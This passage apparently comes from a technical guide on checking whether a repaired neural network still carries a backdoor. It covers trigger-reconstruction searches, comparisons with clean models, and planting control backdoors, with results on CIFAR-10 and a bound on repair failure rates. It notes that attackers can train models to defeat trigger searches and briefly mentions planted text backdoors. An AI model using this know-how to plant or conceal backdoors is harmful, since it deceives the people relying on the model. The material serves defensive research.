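Model B might get a perfect score on this test, because all the triggered inputs carry the found trigger. Using more images measures the found trigger's ASR more precisely but doesn't show whether the planted trigger still works. For example, if the found trigger fails on all of 300 randomly chosen images, the defender can be 95% confident only that the found trigger's true ASR is below about 1%.

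### Searching the repaired model again

A second search can look for a trigger the first one missed, provided it allows a different form. After unlearning a trigger made of a mask and a pattern, the defender could search for a warp, or train a generator that changes each image differently. The defender should then test any trigger this finds on images the search did not use. If a single pattern sends most of them to one label, the defender has reason to continue the repair.

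If the search finds nothing, the model may still have a backdoor, either because the search can't express its form or because the attacker trained the model to resist searches. The modified BadNets attack in *Gradient Shaping* lowered the unlearning score of all four search methods tested on CIFAR-10, including Pixel's from 96.2% to 58.6% and K-arm's from 94.6% to 22.5%. Using several searches therefore helps, but they can all have the same weakness.

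Whatever the search finds may have nothing to do with the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, the planted WaNet trigger worked on only 60.29% of CIFAR-10 images in one unrepaired model, while the guided search succeeded on 100%. A search's success rate evidently doesn't measure how strong the backdoor is.

Min and colleagues searched for small perturbations that would reactivate the backdoor in repaired models, but the perturbations from their first version also fooled a clean model. They had to add a penalty for perturbations that fooled a model from which they had unlearned the planted trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such model.

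Yu found that the planted trigger's direction was nearly parallel to the target label's weights, which strengthens the earlier doubt about guiding a search along that direction.

### Comparing with a clean model

The defender can get a baseline by running the same search on models without a backdoor. Suppose the search finds a pattern that works on 70% of images in the repaired model. If it also finds patterns that work on 65% to 75% of images in several clean models, the result is not evidence of a surviving backdoor. If the patterns it finds in the clean models work on only about 5% of images, the repaired model has an unusual weakness.

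The defender can also test the pattern from the repaired model on a clean model, as *Gradient Shaping* does with its reconstructed triggers. A pattern that works equally well on both models is probably a natural shortcut.

The main obstacle is finding a suitable clean model. A defender who could train one from scratch would usually not need to repair the suspect model. A defender who uses an earlier public version, like the one used for the CLIP backdoors, has to trust that nobody poisoned it. The defender could also train a smaller model on their own data, but any difference might then come from its design or training.

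Even with a good reference, the comparison could lead a defender to mistake a real backdoor for a natural shortcut, because a trigger like Narcissus, made from features of the target class, may also have some effect on a clean model.

### Planting a control backdoor

A defender can also plant a backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and check whether the repair removes it. Because the defender knows this trigger, they can measure its attack success rate directly. The trigger search and the unlearning must not use that knowledge, or the test will show only that the model can unlearn a known trigger.

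For example, one person could plant a warp in a copy of the model and give the copy to a colleague, who runs the usual search and repair. The first person then measures the warp's ASR. If it is still 90%, the repair can't remove that kind of backdoor, and a low ASR for the reconstructed trigger in the original model should not reassure anyone. A second warped copy, fine-tuned for as long on clean images alone, would show whether using the reconstructed trigger made any difference.

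The defender should plant the control in a copy of the model because new backdoors can disturb old ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments with ten triggers, planting one sometimes disabled another. The control should also have its own target label, so that the defender can tell which backdoor the search has found.

The planted trigger may still work after the repair removes the control, because the attacker's backdoor may take another form or may have had extra training that the control lacked. Transfer between deliberately planted text backdoors also depended on what the backdoors did, so a control with a different output from the attacker's backdoor may not reliably show whether the repair worked.

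Several controls of different kinds give better evidence, but the number needed is large. If a repair removes all *n* control backdoors, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If unlearning removes every control backdoor, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 45% with five controls and 14% with twenty, however many images the defender uses to test each one. The calculation assumes that the attacker's backdoor is a random draw from the same collection as the controls, but an attacker who can guess what defenders usually plant will choose something else.
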